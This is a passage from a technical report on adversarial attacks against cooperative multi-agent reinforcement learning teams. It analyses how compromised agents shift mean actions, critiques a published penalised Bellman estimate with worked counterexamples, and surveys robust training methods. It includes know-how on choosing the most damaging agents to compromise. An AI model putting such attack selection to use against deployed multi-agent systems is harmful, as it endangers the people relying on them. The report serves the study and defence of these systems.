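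The inequality is also false as written, because $2^{1/p}\xi$ is an upper bound on the shift, not its expected value. If the adversarial policy is identical to the cooperative one, $\pi_\alpha = \pi_\beta$, then given the same random draws, the compromised agents act as they would have anyway and the mean action does not move. For ξ = 0.125 and 1,000 agents, the formula gives a probability of at most 0.013 that the shift differs from 0.25 by more than 0.1, but here the shift is 0, so it always does. The mistake enters the proof where the upper bound replaces the expected value, just before the step that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent terms differs from its own expected value by more than a given amount.

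A one-sided version does hold. Compare the attacked team with an unattacked one that uses the same random draws, so that an agent's action differs only if the adversary replaced it. On average, at most Nξ actions differ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\Big(\|\nu-\nu_\beta\|_p \ge 2^{1/p}\xi + \delta\Big) \le \exp\!\big(-2N\delta^2/2^{2/p}\big),$$

which is half the published tail. Under full control, no more than k actions can differ, so the shift never exceeds $2^{1/p}\xi$ at all.

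The comparison needs shared random draws because chance alone can change the mean action. If two unattacked teams of 64 agents choose uniformly at random among five actions, their mean actions differ by about 0.28 in $\ell_1$ norm on average, which is more than eight attackers can add. With 1,000 agents per team, the average difference is about 0.07. A single step therefore gives little evidence of an attack in a small team. Over many steps, the chance differences average out, while an attacker can keep shifting the mean in the same direction.

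### Harm through the reward and harm through the response

The changed mean action does harm directly, by entering the reward $R(s, a, \mu, \nu)$ and the transition probabilities, and indirectly, by distorting the averages that healthy agents act on, which include the attackers. In mean-field Q-learning, the indirect effect comes one step later, through the previous mean action. Under a policy $\pi_\beta(a^i \mid s^i, \mu)$, it comes only after the attackers' actions have changed some agents' states.

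A small example separates the two effects. Let the reward be the share of agents that advance, and let compromised agents never advance. Each healthy agent looks at the share x that advanced one step earlier and advances with probability $1/(1+e^{4-8x})$. This is how a Boltzmann policy with temperature 1 responds in the up-or-down game of Yang and colleagues, with "up" standing for advancing. In a large team, the share then follows

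$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1-\xi}{1+e^{4-8x_t}}.$$

The table starts from a team in which almost everyone advances.

| Perturbed share ξ | Share advancing if healthy agents do not react | Share advancing in the long run if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Up to ξ = 0.15, the healthy agents' reaction adds moderately to the loss. Beyond about 0.16, a majority of agents cannot keep advancing, and the healthy agents cause one another to stop. At ξ = 0.20, more than half the team still advances for seven steps, but fewer than 4% do by the eleventh.

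Once the share has settled at its long-run level, the mean action has moved by 1.92 in $\ell_1$ norm, nearly five times the bound of 2ξ = 0.4. This does not violate the bound, which applies to a single moment with agents' observations held fixed. The mean action can move further as healthy agents react to the shift. A worst-case estimate that assumes a shift of at most 2ξ at every step can therefore miss most of the damage in a team whose agents tend to copy the majority.

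### Few agents fully, or many agents slightly

In a team of 64, attacking eight agents with ε = 1 and attacking all 64 with ε = 0.125 give the same perturbed share, 0.125, and the same bound on the mean action. The first attack replaces exactly eight actions in every step. The second replaces eight on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and at least twelve in about 10% of steps. If the reward has a threshold, as in the team of ten that needed eight workers, the steps with many replaced actions can matter more than the average.

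The attacks also differ over time. Suppose each agent's job takes five correct actions in a row. The concentrated attack permanently stops eight agents and leaves the other 56 alone, so 87.5% of the team can finish. Under the spread-out attack, each agent gets through five steps undisturbed with probability $0.875^5 = 0.51$, so only about half the team finishes on the first attempt.

Experiments by Li and colleagues allow attacks to be compared at equal ξ, although they were not designed for this. In their Battle simulation, they tried seven ways of choosing which agents to compromise, including at random. They compromised the chosen agents either fully or with ε = 0.5, trained an adversarial policy for them, and recorded the team's reward over five random seeds. All four attacks in the table have ξ = 0.25, and a lower reward means more damage.

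| Team size | Attack | Reward, random choice | Reward, most harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 agents, ε = 1 | 97 | 72 |
| 64 | 32 agents, ε = 0.5 | 199 | 78 |
| 144 | 36 agents, ε = 1 | 250 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 agents, ε = 0.5 | 92 | −244 |

The concentrated attack did more damage in the smaller team under all seven methods, though in one case by less than a point, while the spread-out attack did more damage in the larger team under all seven. There were only five seeds and some of the rewards vary widely, but the 330-point gap in the last column is too large to attribute to noise. So ξ did not determine the loss here either.

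In the same experiments, reward fell much more sharply as the adversary neared full control. With 72 randomly chosen agents out of 144, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the team's reward by 208 points, and raising it from 0.7 to 1 reduced it by another 1,693. One plausible reason is that at ε = 0.7 an agent still follows its trained policy in three steps out of ten, and can use them to recover from some of what the adversary does in the other seven.

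An attack can be spread so thinly that no single agent looks wrong. In their preliminary draft *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argue that many small changes to agents' observations can add up if an attacker coordinates them. They propose applying the Fast Gradient Sign Method to n of the N agents. This method shifts every input slightly in the direction that most increases a model's error. They expect the effect to grow as n approaches N.

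If n of N agents' observations each shift by η in the same direction, the mean observation shifts by nη/N, which is never more than the shift in a single observation. Coordinated shifts move the mean further than random ones. With 1,000 agents and η = 0.01, shifting every observation in the same direction moves the mean by 0.01, while shifting them in random directions moves it by only about 0.0003. The mean also varies less than individual observations do. If each observation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.01 is too small to notice in any one agent, but it is about three standard deviations of the mean of 100,000 agents. A policy trained on such steady means may respond badly to the shift, but a defender can also detect it more easily by monitoring the mean than by inspecting agents one by one.

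Fujimoto and Pedersen also suggest keeping the mean action close to uniform, so that the group never settles on predictable behaviour. Doing this by direct replacement can require a large ξ. If all agents choose the same one of five actions, the mean action is 1.6 away from uniform in $\ell_1$ norm, so ξ must be at least 0.8 unless the healthy agents' reactions also move the mean action toward uniform. Neither suggestion has experimental support in the draft, whose experiments attack the beliefs of two players in a trading game.

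### Local shares

Many mean-field agents respond to their neighbours and not to the whole team. The share that matters to agent i is then the average budget among its $N_i$ neighbours,

$$\xi^i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \varepsilon^j.$$

If four of an agent's eight neighbours are fully compromised, the local compromised share is 0.5 and the local mean action can move by up to 1 in $\ell_1$ norm. If these four are the only compromised agents in a team of 1,000, the team-wide share is 0.004 and the team-wide mean action can move by at most 0.008.

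Neighbours may also carry different weights. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, let each agent respond to its own weighted average, in which agent j has weight $W(i,j)$ and agent i's weights sum to 1. The local share becomes $\sum_j W(i,j)\,\varepsilon^j$, and its average over the team is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \xi^i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \varepsilon^j \sum_i W(i,j).$$

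The inner sum is agent j's total influence. If it equals 1 for every agent, the average local share is ξ. But if 1,000 agents each give half their weight to one leader, compromising only the leader makes the average local share 0.5, even though ξ is 0.001.

Mondal and colleagues rule out such leaders by requiring every agent's total influence to be 1. They also require the reward to be affine in the averages, meaning that it is a sum of their entries with constant weights, plus a term that depends on the agent's own state and action. Under these conditions, the average reward over the team depends on the local averages only through the team-wide ones, so the attackers' locations don't affect the immediate team reward. They prove that the gap between the finite team's value and its mean-field value is of order $(\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|})/\sqrt{N}$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ and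 $|\mathcal{U}|$ are the numbers of local states and actions.

The theorem requires only that transitions vary smoothly with the local average, which is too weak. Suppose the agents form a ring, each observes only the next one, and local states are 0 or 1. An agent's next state is 1 with probability equal to the square of the local share of 1s. With one neighbour, that share is either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither, so each agent copies its neighbour's state. If half the team starts in state 1, half stays in state 1. The mean-field model instead squares the team-wide share and predicts 0.25 after one step and 0.06 after two. Adding agents does not close this gap, even though the example meets all the theorem's conditions when the discount factor is below 0.2. When each agent has few neighbours, the transitions also need to be close to linear in the average. In a simulation by Mondal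 and colleagues of firms with five neighbours each, the error fell as the number of firms grew, even with mildly non-linear rewards.

*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the unequal weights and describes them with a graphon, a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two positions in a continuum of agents. Each agent estimates its weighted average from a small sample of neighbours. Sampling saves computation, but some samples will contain a high share of attackers by chance. If 12.5% of the agents are compromised and each agent samples eight others at random, about 1.1% of the samples contain at least four attackers. In a team of 1,000, about eleven agents per step then respond to an average that is at least half adversarial, even though attackers do not surround any of them.

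To examine where a single compromised agent does harm, Li and colleagues train an estimate of each agent's value under attack, raise ξ from 0 to 1/N, and map the drop in value for each teammate. In Battle, the drop is largest in the attacker's own row. In a taxi-dispatch simulation, it is largest for taxis to the left, which they attribute to the attacker blocking the way to the busy centre. But the estimate's only inputs are the agent's own state, the state distribution, the agent's own budget and ξ. None of them contains the attacker's position, so the map would look the same whichever teammate had failed. It can therefore show which positions depend most on the average, but not which teammates a particular attacker affects.

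### Error bounds for teams of unlike agents

Compromised agents can also be treated as a separate class in the team, with their own policy. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, derive error bounds for teams of K classes, with $N_k$ interchangeable agents in class k. Each class can have its own reward, transitions and policy. The size of the error depends on which inputs determine the reward and transitions.

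If rewards and transitions depend on each class in proportion to its size, the gap between the finite team's value and its mean-field value is of order $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sqrt{N_k}$. If they depend on the distribution within each class, regardless of its size, the order is $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$. Both expressions are multiplied by $\sqrt{|\mathcal{X}|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal{U}|}$. When only the distribution of the combined population matters, the error combines the first expression with $1/\sqrt{N}$. The table gives the first two expressions for a delivery fleet, without their constants.

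| Fleet | Response in proportion to class size | Response to each class separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drones | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 990 drones, 10 vans | 0.035 | 0.35 |
| 99,990 drones, 10 vans | 0.0032 | 0.32 |

In the first case, the error keeps shrinking as the fleet grows, but in the second, the ten vans keep it above 0.3 no matter how many drones join.

The theorems also require certain constants to be small. Let $L_P$ and $L_Q$ bound how much the transitions and the policies change per unit of $\ell_1$ change in the population. The bounds for the first and third cases require $\gamma S_P < 1$, where $S_P = 1 + L_Q + L_P(2 + L_Q)$, and the second has a similar condition. With γ = 0.95, $L_Q$ has to be below 0.053 even if the transitions do not depend on the population. Moving the entire team from one state to another can then change an agent's action probabilities by at most about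 five percentage points. The crowd-following agents above have $L_Q = 2$ if an agent's last action counts as part of its state, and the theorem would cover them only for γ below 1/3. The guarantee therefore does not cover teams whose healthy agents react strongly to a corrupted average.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound can still be far too large to use. One example is a team of 1,000 identical agents with four states, five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, γ = 0.9 and $L_P = L_Q = 0.02$. The first theorem limits the error to about 164, although the team value cannot exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 27 million agents. The theorems by Mondal and colleagues are informative about how the error scales with the class sizes, but not about how large a team has to be.

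This scaling matters most when the number of attackers stays fixed while the team grows. Eight attackers make up 12.5% of a team of 64, 0.8% of a team of 1,000 and 0.08% of a team of 10,000. If they affect the others only in proportion to their number, the damage per agent tends to zero as the team grows, and a mean-field model can leave them out. But if one of them stands in the only gateway the team can use, it can stop all the reward at any team size. The reward then depends on what this small class does, so the second expression applies, and with eight attackers it never falls below $1/\sqrt{8} = 0.35$.

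## Estimating the worst case with a penalised Bellman equation

To measure how much damage a given set of compromised agents can do, an engineer can train an adversarial policy for them and record the reward that remains. Li and colleagues report that this takes several hours per set, and a team of 64 has about 4.4 billion sets of eight. They therefore estimate the worst case without training an attack. Their method subtracts a penalty from the ordinary Bellman equation at every step, which represents the most that the attackers could take away. The method learns from recordings of the team working undisturbed.

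They say that replacing the worst case with a penalty is exact. Similar replacements are exact for some simpler problems, but a calculation with four numbers shows that this one is not, and that it can overstate the harm many times over.

### Turning a worst case into a penalty

Suppose an agent picks action A with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.3, and estimates their rewards at 5 and 3. Its expected reward is then 4.4. If each estimate can be off by up to 1, the expected reward can fall by up to 1. If the sizes of the two errors add up to at most 1, the worst case is an error of 1 on A, which lowers the expected reward by 0.7. If the squares of the errors add up to at most 1, the expected reward can fall by up to 0.76.

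Each of these losses is a norm of the list (0.7, 0.3): the sum of its entries, its largest entry and its length. The general rule is

$$\min_{\|u\|_p \le \rho}\ \sum_a u(a)\,z(a) = -\rho\,\|z\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $\ell_q$ is the dual norm of $\ell_p$. A search over infinitely many possible errors reduces to one subtraction.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) applied this rule to single-agent Markov decision processes in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. They prove that the worst-case value of a policy under uncertain rewards solves the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty subtracted in every state. If the reward errors in state s have length at most α, the penalty is $\alpha\,\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|$. The theorem applies to rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the errors in one state do not restrict the errors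 in another. Many learning algorithms already used a penalty of this kind, called a regulariser, to stabilise training or encourage exploration. The theorem helps to explain why the resulting policies often tolerate errors in the reward.

When transition probabilities are also uncertain, with changes of length at most α′, the penalty gains a second term, $\alpha' \gamma\, \|v\|\, \|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|$, which depends on the value function v. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy in two ways, with the penalised equation and by searching for the worst case at every update. The two values agreed, but the penalised equation took 0.02 seconds and the search took 54.8. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds an algorithm that learns the penalised values from experience.

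Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in the transition penalty. In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, they point out that probabilities sum to one, so any changes to them must sum to zero. Adding a constant to v then makes no difference to the worst-case loss, and the penalty should replace $\|v\|_q$ with the centred norm

$$\kappa_q(v) = \min_{\omega}\, \|v - \omega \mathbf{1}\|_q,$$

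in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones.

Suppose 25 states all give a reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.95, each state has a value of 20 whatever the transitions are, and the centred norm is zero. The plain $\ell_2$ norm is 100, and with a radius α′ of 0.01 it would lower the value of every state from 20 to about 10.3 under a deterministic policy. Later papers, such as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), use the centred norm.

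*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a bonus for visiting a wide range of states. Adding the bonus exactly solves a problem with uncertain rewards, but it gives only a lower bound on performance when transitions are uncertain.

### Four products

Li and colleagues extend the approach to a team whose actions and averages both change under attack. Take one agent i in a given local state, with a given state distribution. Let $Q(a, b)$ be the reward plus the discounted next value when the agent takes action a and a teammate takes action b. If the agent acts by $\hat\pi^i$ and the mean action is ν, the expected value is

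$$\sum_{a,b} \hat\pi^i(a)\,\nu(b)\,Q(a,b).$$

The published formula puts the whole mean action ν inside Q, where this report puts b. Taken literally, that formula would make Q independent of b, so any change in the weights ν(b) would cancel out of the sum. The table $Q(a,b)$ avoids this problem and is also the form that Yang and colleagues' pairwise split produces.

Now write $x = \hat\pi^i - \pi^i_\beta$ for the change in the agent's policy and $y = \nu - \nu_\beta$ for the change in the mean action. Multiplying out gives four products:

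$$\sum_{a,b} \hat\pi^i \nu\, Q = \underbrace{\sum_{a,b} \pi^i_\beta\, \nu_\beta\, Q}_{\text{unperturbed}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a,b} x\, \nu_\beta\, Q}_{\text{individual}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a,b} \pi^i_\beta\, y\, Q}_{\text{population}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a,b} x\, y\, Q}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Li and colleagues drop the constant $2^{1/p}$, so the bounds on the policy and the mean action limit the $\ell_p$ norm of x to $\varepsilon^i$ and that of y to ξ. Dropping it makes no difference under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which they use in their main experiments. The individual sum multiplies Q by the table of products $x(a)\,\nu_\beta(b)$. The $\ell_p$ norm of that table is at most $\varepsilon^i$, because a probability distribution never has a norm above 1. By the same reasoning, the norm of the corresponding table is at most ξ in the population sum and $\varepsilon^i \xi$ in the interaction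 sum.

They then take the worst case of each sum separately. Their tool is the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, a general theorem that swaps a constrained optimisation problem for its dual, and for sums of this kind it amounts to the dual-norm rule. The result is the regularised mean-field Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{B}^R V)(s^i, \mu) = (\mathcal{B}^{\pi_\beta} V)(s^i, \mu) - (\varepsilon^i + \xi + \varepsilon^i \xi)\,\|Q\|_q,$$

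where $\mathcal{B}^{\pi_\beta}$ is the ordinary Bellman backup of the unperturbed team.

The $\varepsilon^i$ term represents the team's loss from the agent's own wrong actions, the $\xi$ term its loss from the shifted average, and the $\varepsilon^i \xi$ term the combination of the two. If the adversary fully controls eight of 64 agents, the norm's coefficient is 0.125 for a healthy agent and 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25 for a compromised one.

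### Contraction and training

Li and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, so repeated application converges, as it does for the planner's equation in mean-field control. They compute Q in advance from the unperturbed team and do not update it afterwards. Two candidate value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ therefore receive the same penalty, which cancels in their difference:

$$\max\big|\mathcal{B}^R V_1 - \mathcal{B}^R V_2\big| = \max\big|\mathcal{B}^{\pi_\beta} V_1 - \mathcal{B}^{\pi_\beta} V_2\big| \le \gamma\, \max|V_1 - V_2|.$$

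The argument depends on Q being fixed. Suppose each update recomputed Q from the current V, with γ = 0.95, two actions on each side and only positive entries in Q. Raising V by 1 everywhere would raise each of the four entries by 0.95, or 3.8 in total. For a fully controlled agent with ξ = 0.1 and q = 1, the penalty would rise by 1.2 × 3.8 = 4.56 but the ordinary backup by only 0.95. The new estimate would fall by 3.61, and the next update would magnify the error again. Derman and colleagues face this difficulty because their penalty depends on v, so they limit the size of the transition errors. With 25 states and γ = 0.95, the limit is at most about 0.0105.

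With Q fixed, the solution has a simple form:

$$V(s^i, \mu, \varepsilon^i, \xi) = V_\beta(s^i, \mu) - (\varepsilon^i + \xi + \varepsilon^i \xi)\, D(s^i, \mu), \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \|Q_t\|_q\Big],$$

where $V_\beta$ is the unperturbed value and $Q_t$ is the table at time t. One extra function, D, therefore determines the estimate for every budget and every perturbed share. For a healthy agent the estimated loss is ξD, so three attackers always cost one and a half times as much as two. In the threshold team of ten, where two idle agents cost nothing and three cost everything, no choice of D can reproduce the true losses.

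Training starts with 100 runs of the cooperative policy, which Li and colleagues store as trajectories. They fit a network for Q by reducing the squared difference between $Q$ and $r + \gamma Q'$, where $Q'$ is the value of the next recorded state and action. Then they hold Q fixed and fit a network for V that takes $\varepsilon^i$ and ξ as additional inputs. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws a share ξ at random, marks the agent as compromised with probability ξ, and reduces

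$$\Big[V(s^i, \mu, \varepsilon^i, \xi) - r - \gamma V(s'^i, \mu', \varepsilon^i, \xi) + (\varepsilon^i + \xi + \varepsilon^i \xi)\,\|Q\|_q\Big]^2.$$

All agents share both networks. This training takes about an hour, and afterwards the same value network can score any set of compromised agents.

The pseudocode also includes a step missing from the operator, a search for the changes in the agent's action and the mean action that minimise $\|Q\|_q$, presumably to use that norm in the penalty. When all entries of Q are positive, harmful changes lower Q and so shrink its norm. The search would then reduce the penalty most where the attack can do the most harm.

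Recordings of a healthy team also contain little information about wrong actions. If every agent always takes the same action, the trajectories give a value for only one entry of the table, and the network has to extrapolate the rest. A policy with some randomness covers more actions, but the worst ones will still be rare in the data, and the penalty depends on their values.

### A test with four entries

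Li and colleagues state that the transform introduces no error, because it requires only a convex uncertainty set and a few technical conditions. They attribute the remaining errors to the neural networks and to the search for the most harmful set of agents. The table gives Q for a one-step example with two actions, C and D, which involves neither networks nor a search.

| | Teammate plays C | Teammate plays D |
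|---|---|---|
| Agent plays C | 10 | 6 |
| Agent plays D | 4 | 2 |

In the unperturbed team, everyone plays C and the value is 10. An attacker then perturbs a share ξ = 0.1 of the agents and makes them play D. A healthy agent still plays C, but the average it faces is 90% C and 10% D, so its value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, a loss of 0.4. A fully controlled agent plays D and gets 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8, a loss of 6.2.

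In terms of the four products, the loss of 6.2 consists of 6 from the agent's own switch to D, plus 0.4 from the shifted average, minus 0.2 from the interaction. The interaction reduces the loss because a teammate's switch to D lowers the agent's value less when the agent already plays D (from 4 to 2) than when it plays C (from 10 to 6).

The dual norm of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, so the norm of the four entries is their sum, 22. The penalty for the healthy agent is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, more than five times its true loss. For the fully controlled agent it is 1.2 × 22 = 26.4, which puts the estimated value at −16.4, although no entry in the table is below 2. The published notation leaves unclear which entries the norm covers. If it covers only the entries for the agent's own two actions against the unperturbed mean (10 and 4), the penalties are 1.4 and 16.8, still far above the true losses.

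Most of the excess comes from the mistake that Kumar and colleagues had corrected in the earlier work. To cause a loss of 2.2, the attacker would have to lower the probability of each of the four action pairs by 0.1, so that the probabilities summed to 0.6 instead of 1. For the same reason, adding 100 to every entry raises the healthy agent's penalty to 42.2, although its true loss stays at 0.4.

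Taking the worst case of each sum separately adds a smaller error. For the fully controlled agent, the operator counts the interaction as a loss, although the attack that maximises the other two losses turns it into a gain. Making the interaction harmful would require moving either the agent or the average back towards C, which would reduce the total damage. The same adversarial policy determines both changes, so the attacker cannot choose them freely for each sum. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which studies linked errors in rewards, notes that the known equivalence between robustness and regularisation was proved for rectangular sets and does not cover such errors.

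The sets of allowed x and allowed y are each convex, but this does not justify the claim either, because the interaction sum depends on the products of x and y, and an average of two product tables is usually not a product table. Under the dual-norm rule, the attacker can use any table of the permitted size, including many that no pair x and y can produce.

Li and colleagues also interpret the interaction term geometrically, as the largest change in Q when both the agent's action and the mean action change. When $\varepsilon^i = 0$, the term is zero, even though a change in the mean action alone lowers the healthy agent's Q by 0.4. They present this interpretation as an approximation that their main result does not depend on.

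### Subtracting the best constant

The centred norm corrects the largest error. The changes in the probabilities of the action pairs sum to zero in each of the three sums, so subtracting a constant c from every entry of Q does not affect any of them. The penalty can therefore use the constant that makes the norm smallest:

$$(\varepsilon^i + \xi + \varepsilon^i \xi)\, \min_c \|Q - c\|_q.$$

For q = 1 the best constant is a median of the entries. With c = 5, the distances from 10, 6, 4 and 2 are 5, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 10. The penalties fall to 1.0 and 12.0, and adding 100 to every entry does not change these penalties.

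Centring each sum separately gives an even closer estimate. Against the unperturbed mean, the agent's own actions have values 10 and 4, so their centred $\ell_1$ norm is 6. For an agent that plays C, the teammate's actions have values 10 and 6, so their centred norm is 4. Subtracting constants from each row and column of the interaction sum gives a minimum norm of 2. The penalty for the healthy agent is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is exact. For the fully controlled agent it is 6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 6.6, which is 0.4 too high only because the penalty adds the interaction term of 0.2 instead of subtracting it.

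A different argument avoids that double counting. If one draws the agent's action and a teammate's action independently, the attack leaves both unchanged with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon^i)(1-\xi)$. In the remaining cases, the value can at worst drop from the largest entry to the smallest, so the loss is at most

$$(\varepsilon^i + \xi - \varepsilon^i \xi)\,(\max Q - \min Q).$$

The product now has a minus sign, because a case in which both actions change should count only once. The table compares the estimates.

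| Estimate of the one-step loss | Healthy agent | Fully controlled agent |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Published penalty | 2.2 | 26.4 |
| Published penalty, 100 added to every entry | 42.2 | 506.4 |
| Best constant subtracted from Q | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Range of Q, each change counted once | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Each sum centred separately | 0.4 | 6.6 |

With more than two actions, the choice of norm also matters. Suppose an agent's five actions are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and its policy always picks the best one. An adversary with full control then lowers the value by 8. The centred $\ell_1$ norm gives 12, because the $\ell_\infty$ bound allows several probabilities to change by 1 at once. If p = 1 instead, the dual norm is $\ell_\infty$, and its centred version is half the range of the values, which is 4. Multiplying by the constant $2^{1/p} = 2$ gives 8, the true loss. Without this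 constant, which Li and colleagues leave out, the centred penalty would be half the true loss.

### Errors over many steps

The operator subtracts its penalty at every step, so a small excess in the penalty adds up. For example, if a team receives a reward of 1 per step whatever its members do, and γ = 0.95, then all four entries of Q are 20 and their sum is 80. For a healthy agent with ξ = 0.1, the penalty is 8 per step, or 160 in total after discounting. The estimated value is 20 − 160 = −140, although no attack can reduce this team's reward. The centred norm is zero here, so using it gives the correct value of 20.

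An attack also changes which states the team reaches, and centring does not correct for this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation holds Q fixed and leaves out the perturbed mean's effect on the transitions. The performance-difference formula also uses the unperturbed Q, so using it is not wrong in itself, but the operator evaluates it in the states that the unperturbed team visits rather than those that the compromised team reaches.

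A robot near a bridge shows how much this can matter. On open ground it earns 1 per step. A wrong move takes it onto the bridge, where it still earns 1 per step and its trained policy would lead it straight back. A wrong move on the bridge sends it over the edge, and it earns nothing from that step on. With γ = 0.95, both moves on open ground have a Q-value of 20, so the centred penalty there is zero. An attacker with full control can force two wrong moves in a row, which reduces the value from 20 to 1. The unperturbed robot never visits the bridge, so its trajectories contain no sign of the danger.

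In this example the published penalty is at least pessimistic, but only because the chosen rewards make the values on open ground large. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the attack still causes a loss of 19, but both Q-values on open ground become zero, and so does the published penalty. Over many steps, the estimated value can therefore be far below or far above the true robust value.

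### Agreement with trained attacks

The best direct evidence for the estimate comes from a comparison with real attacks. Li and colleagues trained adversarial policies with reinforcement learning and compared the reward that remained under attack with the value their operator had predicted. The Pearson correlation was 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in the taxi simulation (p < 0.001 for both). They do not report a correlation for their third environment, a flocking simulation.

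These correlations are good evidence that the predicted value falls when the reward under attack falls, but they do not show that the predicted losses have the right size, because a correlation ignores scale and offset. In the four-entry example, a healthy agent truly loses 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 at ξ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The published penalties are 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. With 100 added to every entry, they become 42.2, 84.4 and 126.6, more than a hundred times too high. Both sets have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true losses. A test of exactness would have to compare the predicted and measured losses in points of reward.

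Differences in the number of compromised agents can also produce a high correlation. For the Battle team of 144, Li and colleagues report 21 attack results, from seven selection methods each used to choose 18, 36 and 72 agents. The correlation between the remaining reward and the number of compromised agents is −0.97. For the team of 64 it is −0.85, and would be stronger without one result far below the rest. If the comparison with trained attacks mixed groups of different sizes, an estimate based only on the number of compromised agents could have done about as well.

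The estimate is meant to find the agents whose failure would do the most damage, so it matters more whether it can distinguish between groups of the same size. The plain norm can get this wrong. Suppose one agent's two actions are both worth 20 and another's are worth 10 and 4. The norms are 40 and 14, so the first agent looks more critical, although only the second can do harm by choosing the wrong action. The centred norms are 0 and 6. Still, Li and colleagues tried two ways of using the estimate to choose which agents to attack, and the better one did more damage than every alternative in 17 of 18 tasks, with the same number of attackers in each comparison. The estimate therefore seems to contain useful information about individual agents, at least in these environments. This may be partly because agents in valuable positions, such as those closest to the enemy in Battle, have both large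 Q-values and a large influence on the outcome. Running the same selection with the centred norm would help to separate the two, but they do not report this.

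## Training a team to withstand compromised members

So far the team's policy has been fixed and only the damage was in question. Training can also look for a policy that loses less under attack. For a known set $\mathcal{K}$ of compromised agents, this is the max-min problem

$$\max_{\pi_\beta}\ \min_{\pi_\alpha}\ V_{\pi_\beta,\pi_\alpha}(s, \mathcal{K}).$$

The inner minimum is the team's value under the worst adversarial policy, and the outer maximum picks the cooperative policy that makes this value highest. Algorithms usually improve the attacker for a while, then the team, and repeat.

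A team trained against one set of compromised members can fail against another. Suppose three robots, each with its own policy, choose between a left and a right door, and the team earns 1 if at least two of them push the same door. A compromised robot pushes neither. If robot 1 is always compromised in training, robots 2 and 3 learn to push the left door. Robot 1 learns nothing, because the attacker replaces all its actions, so its policy may choose the right door. If it does, and robot 2 is the one compromised in deployment, robots 1 and 3 push different doors and the team earns 0. If all three policies chose the left door, the team would earn 1 whichever robot was compromised.

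Training against every set of compromised members is rarely possible because a team of $N$ agents has $2^N$ such sets, counting the empty one, or 1,024 for ten agents and about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for a hundred. Some methods, such as M3DDPG and ROMAX, avoid choosing among the sets by treating all of an agent's teammates as attackers. Full-strength attacks would then leave the agent nothing to learn, as in the door example, where no policy earns any reward once the other two robots have failed. These methods therefore have to keep the perturbations small. Others, such as ROM-Q, prepare for the sets separately, so each set gets little training.

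*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) trained a new attacker against each finished policy and found that success in training can be misleading. M3DDPG, ROMAX, ROM-Q and ERNIE (a method that makes policies less sensitive to small changes) had all done well against the attackers used in training but failed against the new ones.

### Beliefs about who is compromised

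In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) have the healthy agents infer which agent is compromised. At the start of an episode, each agent is randomly assigned a type $\theta^i$, which is 1 if the agent is compromised and 0 otherwise. The attacker controls one agent for the whole episode and replaces all its actions. A healthy agent knows only its own history $H^i$ of observations and actions, and uses Bayes' rule to form a belief $b^i = p(\theta \mid H^i)$ about the agents' types.

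Suppose 10% of robots are compromised, a healthy robot pushes in 90% of steps, and a compromised one pushes in 30%. After one missed push, the probability that a robot is compromised rises from 10% to 44%. It rises to 84% after two misses in a row and 97% after three.

Li, Guo and colleagues contrast two objectives:

$$\max_{\pi_\beta} \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_\theta(s)\Big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\pi_\beta} \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\pi_\alpha} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

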